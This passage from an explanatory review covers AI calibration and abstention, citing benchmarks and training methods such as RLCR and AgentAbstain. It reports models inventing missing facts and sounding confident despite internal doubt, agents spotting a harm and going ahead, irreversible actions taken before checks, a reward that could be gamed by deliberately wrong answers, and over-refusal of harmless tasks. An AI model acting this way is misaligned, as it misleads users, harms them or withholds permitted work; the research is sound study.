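Damani and colleagues took a different approach. Their method, RLCR, trains a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which measures how far the stated confidence was from the outcome.

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

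$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. The remaining $p^2$ grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property is easy to lose. If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm used in cross-entropy would cause the same problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive zero.

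The experiment used the same model and questions as the right-or-wrong training described earlier. The last column shows an alternative in which a second, separately trained model estimates whether the first model's answers are right.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | Right-or-wrong reward plus separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Calibration error on the trained task | 37% | 3% | 7% |
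| Accuracy on six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Calibration error on six other tasks | 46% | 21% | 24% |

RLCR nearly removed the miscalibration on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. It also greatly reduced calibration error on other tasks, but the remaining 21% is still too high for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics instead, RLCR cut calibration error from 26% to 10% on mathematics and from 49% to 25% on other tasks.

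A model trained with RLCR abstains only if someone adds a rule, such as withholding every answer below 80% confidence. RLEC trains the model to make this decision itself, and the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model met its targets slightly better than an RLCR model of the same size. Their risk-coverage curves were about equally good, so RLEC's main advantage is finer control. The RLCR model gave confidence levels only in steps of ten percentage points, while the RLEC model responded to changes of a single point.

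### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rested on a false premise, had no known answer or depended on recent events. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

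The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where the same training had improved accuracy. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell. The models often invented information that was missing from the questions. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer.

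*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. If that is right, the models need training that rewards them for acting on this internal signal.

In AbstentionBench, model size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the effect of a kind of training than about current models. RLCR and RLEC both use reinforcement learning and made models more cautious when unsure, which suggests that the problem lies in what the training rewards.

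Most of the evidence on abstention training comes from questions with known answers, because a program can grade them easily. A model that has learned not to answer obscure trivia questions may still delete the wrong database, and none of the training experiments above tests whether learning to abstain from answering also makes a model more cautious when it takes actions.

### Agents that should stop

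A few tests examine agents' actions, but they mostly measure existing models rather than models trained to abstain. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 17 models attempted 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should complete one and decline the other. The agent must get both right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

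The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have refused. They were no more likely to abstain correctly when an action would change something (58.5%) than when the task only asked for information (61.8%). In tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent.

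Simply telling an agent when to quit can make it safer. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving things like bank transfers, door locks and health records. Telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

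| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The study found only a small loss of helpfulness, but every scenario was deliberately risky and ambiguous, so it can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. It also relied on a language model to simulate the tools and judge the results. Still, the comparison between the two instructions suggests that agents need to know when to quit, not just that they're allowed to. Anthropic's internal research model also ended impossible tasks more readily when it had explicit permission.

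### Confident hazards

The main objection to abstention is that it depends on doubt, but models are confident in their worst misclassifications of hazards. In the three-action example, the filter passes a hazard with an estimated probability of 0.01% without asking anyone, because that estimate is far below the 1.5% threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the objection some support, because if confidence drives a model's decision to abstain, false confidence will stop it from abstaining.

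In earlier results, when GPT-6 Sol judged whether text contained invented information, its confidence was below 0.9 in 12% of its decisions and in 31% of its errors. Sending those low-confidence decisions to a person would have caught errors at more than twice the rate of random checks, but would have missed 69% of them.

Training can change the confidence itself. After RLCR training, a randomly chosen right answer on an unfamiliar task had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time. After training that rewarded only correctness, the figure was 50%, which is chance. Some errors that would have come with full confidence now came with less, so a threshold could catch them. But 68% is still a weak signal, and RLEC's results on obscure facts suggest that some confident errors survive this kind of training.

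A separate detector may catch errors that the model's own confidence doesn't reveal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy often made a model's confidence less useful, especially for Llama, but a new probe trained on the updated model still worked well. Detectors are weaker on unfamiliar material. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues' separate classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. On other tasks, the classifier fell to 55% and RLCR to 60%.

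Disagreement between a system's own decisions is another possible signal that it should abstain. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares its decisions on two versions of a message, one in plain English and one that mixes languages. If the decisions differ, the system sends the message to a person, however confident it was about each version. This check can't catch a hazard that the system misreads the same way both times.

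For agents, better confidence estimates may not be enough. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks in which no single screen looks dangerous. For example, one page shows that a spa session includes a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Apart from one agent that often failed at harmless tasks too, the open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the conflict in one sentence, general-purpose models went ahead in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs.

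The agents had nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact, and they recognised the harm when the researchers asked them about the same screens. With reasoning switched on, they often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. One version of DeepSeek did this in more than 80% of its harmful runs. An agent that describes the danger and goes ahead is ignoring the hazard rather than misclassifying it, so asking it to be less confident about its labels might not stop it.

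### Checks before irreversible actions

The third reply to the objection is to require the agent to ask before certain actions, however confident it is. If deleting a live database is 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm, asking is worthwhile once the probability of a hazard reaches 0.0015%. Hardly any system can estimate probabilities that small, so it is simpler and safer to ask every time.

The check on a destructive action has to come from outside the model, because a model that thinks an action is harmless will confirm it. A confirmation setting that the model can switch on itself therefore offers no protection. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects the application running the model to the programs providing the tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that either side can ask the user before a destructive action,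 but that each may leave it to the other. The tool provider can ask only if the application supports such requests. If it doesn't, the standard does not specify whether the provider should go ahead or refuse.

A rule stored in the agent's memory is also fragile. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file from a personal development machine and tells it not to bother checking first. The agent saves this as a general preference for action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". A later user request would remove a step that protects access to stored data. Agents without the saved note did nothing unsafe in ten trials.

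Asking a person about every action would be unworkable, so someone has to decide which actions need a check. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when background agents should involve a person, uses instructions that call for a check if an action is destructive, costly, sensitive or hard to reverse, among other things. Under these instructions, high confidence alone is not enough to go ahead. This is sensible, but it still relies partly on the agent's judgment, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may also judge the deletion to be reversible. The company that hosts the data can better apply the rule because it knows what the command will delete.

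There is little direct evidence for such checks. Zhou and colleagues found that the same warning stopped agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it appeared on screen, so a warning that the agent only reads on a confirmation page may not be enough. Approval by a person should be stronger, but only if the person reads the request instead of approving it out of habit. A delay like Railway's is more dependable because it works even if no one is paying attention when the mistake happens.

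### Too much caution, and stops that cause harm

A system that always abstains never misses a hazard, but it also completes no tasks. In the SEAM tests, the five proprietary configurations made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of harmless tasks, depending on its settings. GPT-6.1-sol did best overall at low effort, making the harmful booking in 3.6% of runs and completing 83.6% of harmless tasks. At high effort it made almost no harmful bookings, mostly because it ran out of steps before booking anything.

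*AgentAbstain* found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on its paired tasks, with Opus at 59.4%, but made different kinds of mistakes. Opus declined 79.0% of the tasks it should have refused and completed 76.5% of the others, compared with 65.4% and 90.5% for Gemini. Scores for caution alone would have hidden Gemini's higher completion rate. Opus would suit tasks where mistakes are serious, and Gemini would suit tasks where they are easy to fix.

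Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. In one AgentAbstain task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another. Seven models cancelled the first flight before pointing out that the instructions for the second contradicted each other, which would leave a real traveller with no flight. The agents should have checked the new booking first. An agent should generally settle its doubts before the first step it can't undo, because after that step continuing and stopping may both be unsafe.

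Waiting always carries some risk in a moving car. At 45 mph, the car covers about 100 metres in the five seconds that a remote operator might need to look at a picture and answer. Stopping also carries risks, such as being hit from behind or blocking a lane, as happened on Oak Street in San Francisco. The abstention tests described here use questions, messages and software, so they don't measure the effects of abstaining in a moving car.

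The same weighing of consequences applies when the car can continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down early has little downside and gives the sensors more time to collect data that could resolve the doubt. Early, moderate braking would have been enough in Tempe, even without identifying the object ahead, but slowing down was not enough on the flooded road in San Antonio.
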